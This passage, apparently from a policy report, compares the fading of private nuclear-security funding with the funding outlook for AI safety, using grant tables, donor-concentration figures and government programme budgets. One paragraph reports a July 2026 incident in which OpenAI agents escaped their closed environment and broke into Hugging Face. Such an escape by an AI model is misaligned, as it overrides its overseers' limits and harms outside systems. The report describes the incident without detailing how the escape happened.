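| Bring new people and organisations into the field | $5.5m | 13 | Mixed progress |
| Challenge the theory of nuclear deterrence | $4.3m | 5 | Some progress |
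| Reduce the security risks of expanding nuclear power | $3.1m | 5 | Some progress |
| Support the field's main "anchor" organisations | $12.8m | 10 | Good progress |

The evaluators held 62 interviews between December 2022 and July 2024, about half with grantees and the rest with outside experts and funders. All ten anchor organisations had tried to raise new money, and nearly half had found some. The evaluation counts any amount as a success, so it does not show how much of MacArthur's money other donors replaced. Most of the ten still doubted that they could carry on as before, and a couple described their organisation or the field as in crisis.

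The "good progress" rating therefore measures effort and early results more than financial security. The last interviews also took place only months after the programme ended, too early to show what happened after the final grants ran out.

The notice did help some organisations. Chang and colleagues describe one that used a multi-year MacArthur grant to get matching money from an individual donor, and another that proposed turning its last award into a permanent fund for a nuclear policy fellowship. John Tierney, who directs the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, told Inside Philanthropy that his organisation was stable and would adjust. The harm from an exit depends on the share of each grantee's budget that the departing donor provided, as well as on the total withdrawn.

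### Did the end of the Cold War cause the decline?

Callahan found that most accounts blame the end of the Cold War. The clearest support comes from the Winston Foundation, a small donor that began making grants for nuclear disarmament and conflict prevention in 1986. In the early 1990s its board decided to give away all its assets. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Winston Foundation to Close After 14 Years*, the executive director, John Tirman, said the fund could have more impact in the post-Cold War period by spending its money this way. Even this was a judgement about when the money would do most good, and Tirman did not suggest that the danger had passed.

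The larger exits fit the explanation poorly. The Jones family announced the break-up of its foundation in the same month as the attacks of 11 September 2001. Hewlett made its last nuclear grants in 2014, the year Russia annexed Crimea. MacArthur decided to leave just after its evaluators reported that the nuclear regime was weakening. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine a year later. The MacArthur Foundation's *Statement on Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* warned that the threat of a nuclear detonation had risen to levels unseen since the Cold War, but the foundation did not reverse its decision. Toma lists other reasons for alarm at the time, including the approaching end of New START in February 2026, North Korea's growing stockpile and the danger of a war over Taiwan.

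MacArthur's case suggests that rising danger can even speed up a funder's exit. As relations between the nuclear powers worsened, an agreement became less likely, and the programme fell further behind its goals.

Defenders of the Cold War explanation could reply that the end of the Cold War had a delayed effect. Rohlfing's account of MacArthur fits this argument, since it begins with fading public interest and ends with a board that no longer understood the subject. Tierney told Callahan that arms control was hard to sell to younger donors, who had not grown up with nuclear drills at school. A delayed effect is plausible but hard to test, because it could explain an exit at almost any date after 1991.

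The delayed effect explains the lack of new donors better than it explains the departures. Foundations often change their programmes, and a field can survive this if new funders keep coming. Callahan reports that most of the large foundations built on technology fortunes stayed out of peace and security work. Their founders often preferred narrow problems where they could show quick results. So when Jones, Hewlett and MacArthur left, each for its own reasons, few donors were ready to replace them.

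### Sorting the causes

The table sets five possible causes against the four exits.

| Cause | Ford | W. Alton Jones | Hewlett | MacArthur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger seen as past | No direct evidence | Unlikely | Unlikely | No; it said the danger was rising |
| Progress hard to achieve or measure | Reported by Onderco | Reported by Onderco, but doubtful | Probably contributed | Main stated reason |
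| Programme designed to end | No evidence | No | Stated reason | Stated, but it ended early |
| New leadership or priorities | Likely | Likely, within the family | Stated reason: cybersecurity | Probable, but disputed |
| Donor ceased to exist | No | Yes | No | No |

A change in leadership or priorities is the only cause that plausibly contributed to all four exits. It is also the easiest to apply in hindsight, because any donor that leaves has by definition changed its priorities. It explains an exit only when the change came from outside the nuclear programme, as when the Jones heirs went separate ways or Hewlett found a cause it considered more promising.

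Difficulty in showing progress matters most when a funder has set a fixed date for review. Progress in nuclear policy was hard to measure throughout the decades when MacArthur funded it. The Big Bet added goals with deadlines and a formal review, which required the foundation to decide whether to continue. According to John Cavanagh, who ran a think tank that these foundations supported, this was part of a wider change in which foundations that had once given general support for peace work began to ask for "measurable results".

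### Which causes could reach AI safety donors

An AI safety donor could leave for four of these five reasons without concluding that AI had become safe. How likely a donor is to leave for any of these reasons depends on its goals, how it reviews them and where its money comes from.

Progress in AI safety is hard to measure for the reason Krepon gave, which is that success would mean a catastrophe did not happen. Some intermediate results are easier to count. Coefficient Giving's spending includes fieldbuilding, or bringing people and organisations into the work, and a donor can see whether researchers were trained and hired. But MacArthur's evaluators also found good results at this level and still saw no route to the final goal. Much therefore depends on which goal a donor uses to judge a programme. One that promises a binding international agreement on advanced AI by a certain year would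 be exposed to elections and rivalries, as MacArthur's was. Promising to support a number of capable research groups would be safer, but the programme could then continue for years without reducing the risk.

ORS Impact advised Hewlett to set goals between these extremes, such as stronger relationships with decision-makers or a shared vocabulary between rival governments. An AI safety donor could likewise ask whether regulators had adopted a test that its grantees developed. Meeting such goals would give a board evidence of progress while no treaty was possible.

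Coefficient Giving's method for choosing causes could lead it to cut AI safety grants as other funders arrive, a risk that played little part in the nuclear exits. In its survey of nuclear weapons policy, it considered what a new funder could do and who else was already working on the problem, and noted that governments spend far more than foundations on managing nuclear weapons. AI companies and governments already spend money on safety. If that spending grows, a private donor that regularly reviews who else is working on the problem could reasonably decide that its money would do more good elsewhere. Total funding might then hold up while the independent share of it shrank. So far, Coefficient Giving's commitments have grown along with everyone else's.

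Urgency could lead donors to set up programmes that are meant to end. Amir Pasic, the philanthropy scholar who reviewed security grantmaking in the 1990s, told Inside Philanthropy that big, time-limited bets suit urgent problems where waiting would be hard to defend. Many AI safety donors see their problem this way. A donor that expects the decisive years to come soon may plan to spend most of its money in those years. Its spending would then fall by more than half and stay low, which would count as a fade under the definition used here even though the donor had planned it. Hewlett's fellow funders learned of its time limit too late, so the lack of a published end date is only weak evidence that a programme will last. After MacArthur's exit, its staff concluded that a foundation should plan a programme's end at the start and be clear about it.

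A change of priorities is harder to predict. MacArthur's nuclear work cost about $15 million a year and seems to have relied on a few people inside the foundation to defend it. Coefficient Giving's AI safety programme is many times larger and is central to the organisation's work, so the loss of one programme head would matter less. But a donor that compares causes could decide at any time that another is better, as Hewlett did. Such comparisons currently favour AI, and some money may be moving to AI safety from older causes as a result, but a new danger could draw it away.

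AI safety can also lose donors, though probably not in the way the nuclear field lost the W. Alton Jones Foundation. The founder's descendants divided its endowment, which family foundations sometimes do in the third generation so that trustees can follow different interests. Much of the private money for AI safety comes from living donors who made their fortunes recently. They can act faster than a board of heirs, but they can also change their minds faster or lose their fortunes, as happened when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022.

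How a foundation leaves a field matters as well as why. MacArthur gave its grantees nearly three years' notice and about $10 million a year in closing grants, roughly two-thirds of its previous spending. A donor giving $1 billion a year to AI safety would have to set aside $2 billion to leave on similar terms, which it could not do if its fortune had collapsed.

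## Grant records: private money for AI safety in 2025 and 2026

Private funders gave roughly $566 million to AI safety in 2025 and will probably give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Without adjusting for inflation, the 2026 figure is about 40 times the $47 million a year that the nuclear field received before MacArthur left. Both totals are sums from the table in the November 2026 funder bulletin from Manifund, a website where donors fund projects in public.

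Many of the 13 funders in the table pass on other people's money. Longview mainly advises wealthy donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and since 2026 also for Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Moskovitz's fortune also supports Coefficient Giving. Lightcone Commons runs similar rounds for a larger group. The Astralis Foundation and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund each pool gifts from several donors. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, makes small grants to people entering the field, and the Transformative AI Fund supports individuals and new projects. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit that also supports animal welfare. Schmidt Sciences spends the money of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, and the GTR AI Safety Fund spends that of Jan Beckers, a German technology investor.

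| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m | Its stated plan |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Target on a page since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | The most it plans to give |
| Astralis Foundation | – | $100m | Plan; over $60m raised by August |
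| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Its forecast for one round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11m | Ten months, scaled up to twelve |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | – | $10m | Share of a €50m pledge |
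| Manifund | $6m | $8m | Ten months, scaled up to twelve |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1m | $4m | Money left by its predecessor |
| **Total** | **$566m** | **$1,852m** | |

### How reliable the totals are

Some money appears in the table twice. Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot a three-year grant of $25.6 million in 2025, and BlueDot's own grants have a separate row. The Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. The Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026 and became the Transformative AI Fund, is giving away most of its last $2.8 million through Lightcone Commons. Manifund thinks such overlaps make little difference overall. The ones it identifies come to less than $20 million in 2026, or about 1 per cent of the total.

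The forecasts are a bigger problem. In August the bulletin put Longview's 2026 giving at $350 million. Manifund got that figure by doubling the $177 million growth in the running total on Longview's website in the first half of the year. By November Manifund had replaced it with $200 million, a figure from an old hiring page. The overall total hardly changed, only because Manifund had also added Astralis and raised its figures for several other funders. The OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis together account for $650 million of the expected total, more than a third, and all four figures are targets or estimates.

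Coefficient Giving's figures also depend on which grants are counted. The $409 million for 2025 combines $324 million from its AI fund with $85 million from its fund for global catastrophic risks, and some of that $85 million probably went to risks other than AI. Using Coefficient's own, narrower figure of $351 million would reduce the overall 2025 total to $508 million.

Coefficient's public database listed about $287 million in grants for 2026 by the autumn. At least three large grants were missing, including $160 million for Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Adding them brings the total for named grants to about $527 million, roughly half of the expected $1 billion. The estimate for the rest relies on Coefficient's own statement that it is on track, which is plausible given the $352 million it committed in August.

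The table leaves out some donors too, such as the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that made $7 million in grants in 2025. None of the omissions that Manifund lists would change the main result, that private funding more than tripled in a year. Because funding grew so fast, merely returning to its 2025 level would put it 69 per cent below its 2026 level, and five years at that level would count as a fade.

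### Coefficient Giving's share

Coefficient Giving supplied 72 per cent of private money for AI safety in 2025 and will probably supply about 54 per cent in 2026. By comparison, MacArthur supplied about 32 per cent of nuclear funding. The four largest peace funders of the late 1980s and 1990s together supplied 68 per cent of the grants that Aksartova counted, slightly less than Coefficient's share of AI safety funding in 2025.

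Coefficient's share is falling because the other funders' giving is growing faster. Their combined total should rise from $157 million to $852 million, more than fivefold, while Coefficient's rises about two and a half times. But $250 million of that growth comes from the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of its AI grants by November. Without that $250 million, Coefficient's share in 2026 would be 62 per cent.

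Counting grantmakers also makes the field look more diverse than it is. Tallinn used to fund the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round alone, but Moskovitz provides $29 million of the $63 million recommended in the 2026 round. He also planned to give about $5 million to the first Lightcone Commons round. Adding these sums to Coefficient's $1 billion puts the share of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, at about 56 per cent.

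If Coefficient stopped funding AI safety and nobody replaced it, the other funders' $852 million would be 46 per cent of the 2026 total, just below the threshold for a fade. MacArthur's exit from the nuclear field was too small to cause a fade on its own. AI safety therefore depends more on its largest donor than the nuclear field did, although $852 million is still more than all private funders gave in 2025.

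Organisations that want to depend less on Coefficient struggle to do so. In the comments on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from Coefficient's AI teams, the author explains that some good organisations still lack money because they are looking for other funders, whose money is scarcer. Manifund said in the summer that AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in much money from newly convinced donors. There are some exceptions. Astralis has well over a dozen donors, none of them dominant, and refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. Beckers has committed €50 million over three to seven years.

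Coefficient says it has more money than its staff have time to give away. According to the recruitment post, a new AI grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and leaving the position unfilled usually delays those grants by a year. One reader objected that five well-known organisations could each use another $10 million immediately. The author replied that some might not meet Coefficient's standard, while others were waiting for a review that nobody had time to do. If staff time is the limit, Coefficient is spending less than its donors can afford, and a moderate fall in their wealth would not immediately reduce its grants.

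### One billion dollars or two

Coefficient's planned AI spending seems to conflict with another published figure. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Smith (2026) reports from an interview with chief executive Alexander Berger that Coefficient is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026. Manifund's figure is $1 billion.

The larger figure, $2 billion, covers every cause. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that roughly half of it is a $1 billion allocation to global health charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. The other half is AI grants from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, which the recruitment post puts at around $1 billion in 2026.

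But they leave no room for anything else, and Coefficient Giving had committed more than $150 million to biosecurity by September, in addition to its grants for farm animal welfare. Rounding may explain part of the excess, and multi-year grants probably inflate the total too. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might resist their developers, is to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is to receive $68 million over three. The $1 billion is therefore better read as new commitments than as what grantees will spend in 2026.

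The global health money could also make Coefficient's 2027 total misleading. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion* dates the announcement to 23 July 2026, and Coefficient described the increase as a one-off surge. Its total giving could therefore fall by almost half in 2027 without any cut to AI safety.

AI safety is also taking a larger share of Coefficient Giving's budget. The organisation gave just over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), and between a third and two-fifths of that went to AI safety. In 2026 the share is about half, even with the surge in global health funding.

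### Where the next money comes from

Coefficient is growing quickly partly because it expects other donors to follow. It wants organisations to hire and plan now so they can use new money well when it arrives. If the new donors come late or prefer other causes, Coefficient will have helped create payrolls that only it can support.

Most of the expected money is in shares of two AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, owns 26 per cent of the company. That stake was valued at $130 billion in October 2025 (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion*) and about $220 billion in May 2026 (Ransohoff, 2026, *The third wave of American philanthropy*), an increase of about 70 per cent in seven months.

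So far the foundation has given away little of this wealth. It gave $7.6 million in grants in 2024. In October 2025 it promised $25 billion without saying when, and in March 2026 it promised $1 billion over the following year, less than 0.5 per cent of its stake. By June it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience. That programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as the safety of AI models, so counting all of it as AI safety funding would overstate the total.

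Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, values those shares at $112 billion at the IPO price. Anthropic also plans to put 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that price, into a new Public Benefit Fund. None of this money has to go to AI safety, and many of the staff who may donate are interested in global health or animal welfare.

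The pledges are not binding either. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) notes that they depend on the founders remaining willing to give and on the share price. Anthropic matches employees' gifts by up to three to one, and *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* (Weinberg) describes the resulting expense in the figures the company showed prospective investors. Outside shareholders now bear part of that cost, so some may want a less generous match.

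Only one of the two planned stock-market listings has happened. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after a sale at $83 a share that raised a record $81.3 billion. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the shares reached $114.99 that day and were at about $95 by mid-afternoon. The founders' pledge was worth $155 billion at the first price and $128 billion at the second. The $27 billion difference is almost 15 times what all private funders expect to give to AI safety in 2026.

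According to *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* (Dina, 2026), staff could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day. Many cannot sell or give away most of the rest until spring 2027, so large gifts from them are unlikely before then.

OpenAI has not listed its shares. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, moved the listing to 2027, according to Garfinkle's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that investors showed less interest in a private sale of shares than the company had hoped. OpenAI cut its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. Even at the lower valuation, the foundation's 26 per cent would be worth more than Ransohoff assumed, if buyers accept that price and the sale does not shrink the stake much.

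### What a fall in share prices would do

Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimated how much these donors might give. The model adds up the assets of the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's staff, which come to about $370 billion, and assumes that donors pay out 10 per cent a year:

annual giving = assets × payout rate = $370 billion × 10% = $37 billion

If share prices halved, the assets would fall to $185 billion. The effect on giving would depend on how donors set their budgets, so the table compares three rules. For simplicity, the first two rows don't account for the assets shrinking as donors give them away.

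| Donors' rule | Before the fall | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of current value | $37bn | $18.5bn | $18.5bn | $18.5bn |
| 10% of the average value over three years | $37bn | $30.8bn | $24.7bn | $18.5bn |
| The same dollar amount each year | $37bn | $37bn | $37bn | $37bn |

Donors who pay out a fixed percentage would halve their giving at once. Averaging over three years would delay the full cut until the third year. Donors who kept giving $37 billion a year would use up their remaining $185 billion in five years if prices did not recover. Smoothing can therefore protect grantees from a short slump, but not a lasting one.

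The percentage of their wealth that donors give away each year may matter more than the share price. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a conversation between Berger and the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich, Reich says that wealthy people have usually given away only 1 to 1.5 per cent of their wealth a year. At 1.5 per cent, the same assets would produce $5.6 billion a year, 85 per cent less than Ransohoff's estimate. But donors giving at that rate could easily keep their giving steady after a crash, because $5.6 billion would be only 3 per cent of the remaining $185 billion.

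Reich also worries about donor-advised funds, accounts that give a donor the full tax benefit immediately but set no deadline for passing the money on. Berger replies that these funds seem to pay out about 20 per cent a year on average, far more than the 5 per cent required of private foundations. Reich accepts figures of 15 to 20 per cent but points out that some accounts can still pay out nothing for decades. Donor-advised funds could help grantees in one way, because money that a donor has already moved out of AI shares would keep its value if those shares fell.

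Giving could also exceed Ransohoff's estimate. Reich suggests that donors who expect AI to transform the world within ten or twenty years may want to spend much faster, while their money can still make a difference. That would bring more money to AI safety now and less later.

Nobody knows how much of the new money will go to AI safety. Five per cent of $37 billion would be $1.85 billion a year, as much as all private funders expect to give in 2026. Old and new donors together would then give about $3.7 billion a year. If the new money were halved, the total would fall by 25 per cent to about $2.8 billion, which is far too small a drop to call a fade.

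That calculation assumes that the older donors would be unaffected. But Moskovitz and Tuna made their fortune from Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, has also invested heavily in AI. A broad fall in technology shares could reduce funding from both older and newer donors at once. The new donors should make AI safety less dependent on Coefficient, since Berger expects well under half of them to follow its advice, but they would make the field more dependent on the value of a few technology companies. Nuclear funders' older endowments were less exposed to that risk.

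The Next Web argues that a fall in AI shares would reduce funding for independent scrutiny just as the need for scrutiny grew. The first claim is sound, but the second depends on why the shares fell. If AI had improved less than investors hoped, the worst dangers might be further away, and donors might find them less convincing. If companies had instead borrowed too much, their systems would be as dangerous as before, and the companies would have less money to make them safe.

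### The FTX collapse

AI safety has already lost a major donor suddenly. The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money from the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. By August it had promised about $32 million to AI safety. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and the fund shut. Many organisations had to return grants they had received in the preceding three months.

In 2022, Coefficient gave about $73 million to AI safety, the FTX Future Fund $32 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund about $7 million and the Long-Term Future Fund about $5 million. The Future Fund's share of the total was about 27 per cent, close to MacArthur's share of nuclear funding. Unlike MacArthur's grantees, the Future Fund's had almost no warning that their funding would end.

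Funding for AI safety still recovered quickly. In 2024 Coefficient alone committed $168 million, more than the $117 million that all four funders had given in 2022. The two figures use slightly different definitions of AI safety, but the gap is too large for that to explain. The recovery also left the field more dependent on Coefficient, because no donor of similar size replaced FTX.

The collapse did more lasting damage to the nuclear field. The Future Fund was to finance the nuclear grants that Toma expected from Longview. Longview had hired Carl Robichaud, an experienced nuclear grantmaker, and Matthew Gentzel to run the programme. After the bankruptcy they had only about $500,000 to give away in 2023. Coefficient did not make up the difference, because it was raising its standards for new grants and concentrating on AI and biosecurity.

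Without Longview's $10 million, Toma's projection for the nuclear field falls from $42 million to a little over $32 million. That is far below the higher fade threshold for 2024, $52 million, and just above the lower one, $31 million. The second nuclear decline was therefore probably closer to a fade than it appeared from Toma's figures.

The same bankruptcy hit both fields, but only AI safety had another large donor that was ready to give more.

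A fall in Anthropic's shares would probably be less sudden than the collapse of FTX, whose fortune disappeared within days. Anthropic's shares trade on a public market, and donors who are free to sell can move into other investments before a crash. But losing Coefficient would be much harder to absorb than losing FTX was. In 2022 the largest donor survived and could expand. If Coefficient failed now, the other funders would have to more than double their giving to replace it.

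### What AI companies spend themselves

Companies could in principle make up for a fall in donations, since they have far more money than any foundation. Reliable figures for their safety spending are scarce because the leading companies do not seem to publish comparable totals. In 2023 the safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the smaller company Conjecture probably cost about $32 million a year (plausible range $19 million to $54 million). The estimate is based on rough guesses at each team's size, between 5 and 40 people, multiplied by twice a typical salary. It probably omits much of the computing needed for experiments, and it is far out of date, since Anthropic then had only about 160 employees.

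Company funding for outside researchers is easier to trace, and there has been little of it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a joint fund that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic partners set up in late 2023 with just over $10 million. Anthropic's share sale raised about 8,000 times as much. The fund has named no new grantees in 2026, and Manifund believes the fund is winding down.

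A larger commitment came in October 2026, when the chipmaker Nvidia promised British researchers computing worth $250 million over five years for work on the safety and security of AI agents. At about $50 million a year, this would place Nvidia among the larger funders in the table. But computing can't be used to pay salaries, and the dollar value depends on the price Nvidia sets for its own computing.

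An AI company's own safety researchers can study its newest models before release and change how it trains them, which outsiders usually can't do. But the company decides what they study and what they may publish. It also pays them from revenue and investment that a slump would reduce, so its safety spending and donations could fall together.

An incident in July 2026 shows why outside researchers are still needed. AI agents at OpenAI escaped the closed environment they were supposed to work in and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, to investigate. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

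Redwood had the staff for this work largely because of donors. Coefficient had given it $36.6 million the previous November, and Berger told Smith that such organisations would not exist without philanthropy. Berger has an interest in saying so, but a company investigating itself would have had a reason to play down its findings.

Funding from AI shares could weaken this independence if an investigation's funders own part of the company being investigated. When Coefficient invests in a for-profit AI company, it normally gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it has no financial stake in the AI policies it supports. Donors whose wealth consists of Anthropic or OpenAI shares can't easily do the same, but they could reduce the conflict of interest by selling shares before making grants or by giving through a fund they don't control. Even fully independent investigators would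 have needed OpenAI's invitation to examine the July incident, because a grant doesn't give anyone the right to enter a company.

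## Government spending: treaties, agencies and budget lines

Governments, unlike donors, can give inspectors a right of entry and write the duty to pay for inspections into a law or treaty.

An arms control treaty weakens the case for new spending by making the danger look smaller, but it also creates work that governments have to fund, such as cutting up missiles and inspecting bases. A government that stops paying for this work risks breaking a promise to another state. That risk protects the funding for as long as the work lasts, so spending on dismantlement should rise after a treaty and fall once the last missile is gone. Spending on inspections should last as long as the treaty.

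### How Cooperative Threat Reduction began

Congress approved the US programme to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons on the second attempt. After hard-liners attempted a coup in Moscow in August 1991, Senator Sam Nunn and Representative Les Aspin proposed spending defence money on humanitarian aid to the Soviet Union and on safely storing and destroying its weapons. The White House gave them little support, many colleagues saw the plan as foreign aid, and Nunn and Aspin withdrew it. A few weeks later Congress passed a bill with many of the same provisions, sponsored by Nunn and Richard Lugar, a Republican senator.

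Between the two attempts, the senators had read *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, a study by a Harvard group with funding from the Carnegie Corporation and MacArthur. Carnegie's president arranged for its main author, Ashton Carter, to brief Nunn and Lugar and then a larger group of senators, several of whom changed their votes. Soskis (2013), in *Nunn-Lugar Report*, treats the failed first bill as a rough control, because the need and the main sponsor were the same in both attempts but the research was new.

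It is an imperfect control, because the second bill also had a Republican sponsor and dropped much of what had looked like aid. Soviet officials had also come to Washington to ask for help, and Nunn had worried about the weapons before he saw the study. Soskis concludes that Congress might have passed a similar law without the foundations, but almost certainly later. A delay would have mattered because the Soviet Union broke up within weeks of the vote.

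The law let the Defense Department use up to $400 million from its existing budget, so the programme started inside the largest budget in the government and did not have to compete with other foreign aid.

### How the treaties and the money supported each other

When the Soviet Union collapsed, it had more than 11,000 warheads on long-range missiles and bombers in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. In 1994 Russia agreed to cut its forces to the START limits, and the other three agreed to eliminate all the nuclear weapons on their territory. Nikitin and Woolf (2014), in *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*, report that the promise of American money and technical help helped win these agreements. The START treaty also gave Congress a reason to fund that help.

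More than half of the programme's early funding went on dismantling missiles, submarines and bombers. Congress appropriated about $2.4 billion for this between 1993 and 2014, of which Russia received $1.77 billion and Ukraine $593 million. By January 2013 the programme had helped deactivate 7,613 warheads and eliminate 910 land-based missiles, 695 submarine-launched missiles and 155 heavy bombers.

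These counts made the programme unusually easy to defend. A member of Congress could compare the number of destroyed missiles with the number that START required. Later work, such as training laboratory staff or tightening export controls, produced nothing as easy to count. In 2012 the National Academy of Sciences advised the agencies to set clear objectives for such work and explain how those objectives served American security before trying to measure success.

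The programme also survived because its supporters kept finding new reasons for it. They first presented it as an emergency response to Soviet collapse, then as long-term protection against the spread of weapons, and after 2001 as a defence against terrorism. The House resisted spending outside the former Soviet Union for several years, then allowed up to $50 million for short-term projects in the 2004 budget. Congress removed the limit four years later. Without that change, the programme would have had little left to do when Russia stopped cooperating.

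### The end of work in Russia

American law allowed the work in Russia, but it also required Russia's consent. A 1992 "umbrella agreement" gave American contractors legal protection and access to Russian sites. By 2012 Russia could pay for much of the work itself and objected to letting Americans into sensitive military sites without similar access to American ones. The Pentagon's contracting rules required access to check how Russia used the equipment, which left little room for compromise. The agreement expired in June 2013.

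Under the narrower arrangement that replaced it, the US Energy Department could continue to work with Russia's civilian nuclear agency, but Russia's defence ministry took no part, so joint work on dismantling missiles and securing warheads ended. Most of the remaining nuclear security cooperation stopped around the end of 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea.

The effect on the Pentagon's programme is easy to miss in its total budget. The table uses Nikitin and Woolf's figures for each part. "Nuclear lines" combines funding for dismantling delivery systems and for securing nuclear weapons and materials.

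| Fiscal year | Total | Nuclear lines | Biological work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | $508m | $179m (35%) | $230m (45%) |
| 2013 | $519m | $54m (10%) | $211m (41%) |
| 2014 | $501m | $25m (5%) | $260m (52%) |
| 2015 (request) | $365m | $22m (6%) | $257m (70%) |

Between 2012 and 2014 the total fell by less than 2 per cent, while the nuclear lines fell by 86 per cent. The table slightly understates the nuclear work that remained, because a separate line for border security also paid for catching nuclear smugglers. Even so, the programme's original work nearly disappeared, and anyone who tracked only the total would have missed it.

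Much of this decline reflected success, since the United States had paid to dismantle particular weapons and most of them were gone. The Obama administration asked for $10 million for dismantlement in 2014, compared with $50–70 million a year over the previous decade. It said that most of the eliminations New START required were complete.

The total has since fallen too. The figures below are in 2026 dollars, converted using the annual averages in the Idaho Department of Labor's *Consumer Price Index (CPI-U)* (2026) and, for 2026, the January to July average. The first authorisation, in 1992, was worth about $944 million. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs* (2001), Congress had provided an unadjusted $300 million to $400 million a year up to that date, or about $560 million to $750 million when converted from 2001 prices. The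 2013 budget was worth $738 million.

The *FY2027 Security Cooperation Justification Book* from the Pentagon (now also called the Department of War) lists $283 million for the programme in 2026 and requests $221 million for 2027. The 2026 budget is 62 per cent below the 2013 budget, a cut deep enough to count as a fade if it lasts five years. The programme still has its own act of Congress, which allows the Pentagon to do the work but doesn't set how much it must spend.

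Large international promises had the same weakness. In 2002 the G8, a group of leading industrial states, promised up to $20 billion over ten years for similar work, mainly in Russia, half of it from the United States. Donors met the target, spending a total of $21 billion by 2014. The United States promised another $10 billion for 2012 to 2022, but only if Congress approved the money each year.

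### The Energy Department's account

The Energy Department runs a larger and more durable programme through the National Nuclear Security Administration, which also builds American warheads. The agency's nonproliferation account pays for securing nuclear material, detecting secret weapons programmes and checking exports.

The table gives the account in 2026 dollars. "Core" leaves out construction of plants to dispose of surplus plutonium and nuclear emergency response, which the account has included only since 2016. The 2002 figure is a budget request, taken from the National Nuclear Security Administration's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*. The figures for 2013 and 2015 come from Terryn and Tully (2015), in *Factsheet*, and those for 2026 and 2027 from the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026).

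| Fiscal year | Account at the time | In 2026 dollars | Core, in 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 (request) | $0.77bn | $1.42bn | – |
| 2013 | $2.40bn | $3.41bn | $2.80bn |
| 2015 | $1.62bn | $2.26bn | $1.77bn |
| 2026 | $2.37bn | $2.37bn | $1.87bn |
| 2027 (request) | $2.39bn | $2.39bn, before 2027 inflation | $1.69bn |

The account more than doubled after the attacks of September 2001, while private funding recovered only weakly. The 2026 budget is almost the same as the 2013 budget in nominal terms, but 31 per cent lower after adjusting for inflation. The core is 33 per cent lower after the same adjustment. Neither decline is close to a fade if the peak was near the 2013 level.

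Most of the core's decline happened between 2013 and 2015, even though President Barack Obama had made securing nuclear material a priority. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *FY 2017 Budget* (2016) calls his last request, for $1.8 billion, a further disappointment. Some projects had finished, but Terryn and Tully noted that nearly 2,000 tonnes of weapons-usable material remained at hundreds of sites around the world.

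The account has defenders in Congress that a foundation's grantees lack. Its programme for securing nuclear material works through American companies and 11 national laboratories. The laboratories employ people in particular states, so those states' senators and representatives have a reason to protect the money. But spending at home can also discredit a programme. In 1999 government auditors found that American laboratories had received nearly half the money for a scheme to give Russian weapons scientists civilian work, while Russian institutes had received about a third. Congress cut the funding and capped the laboratories' share at 35 per cent.

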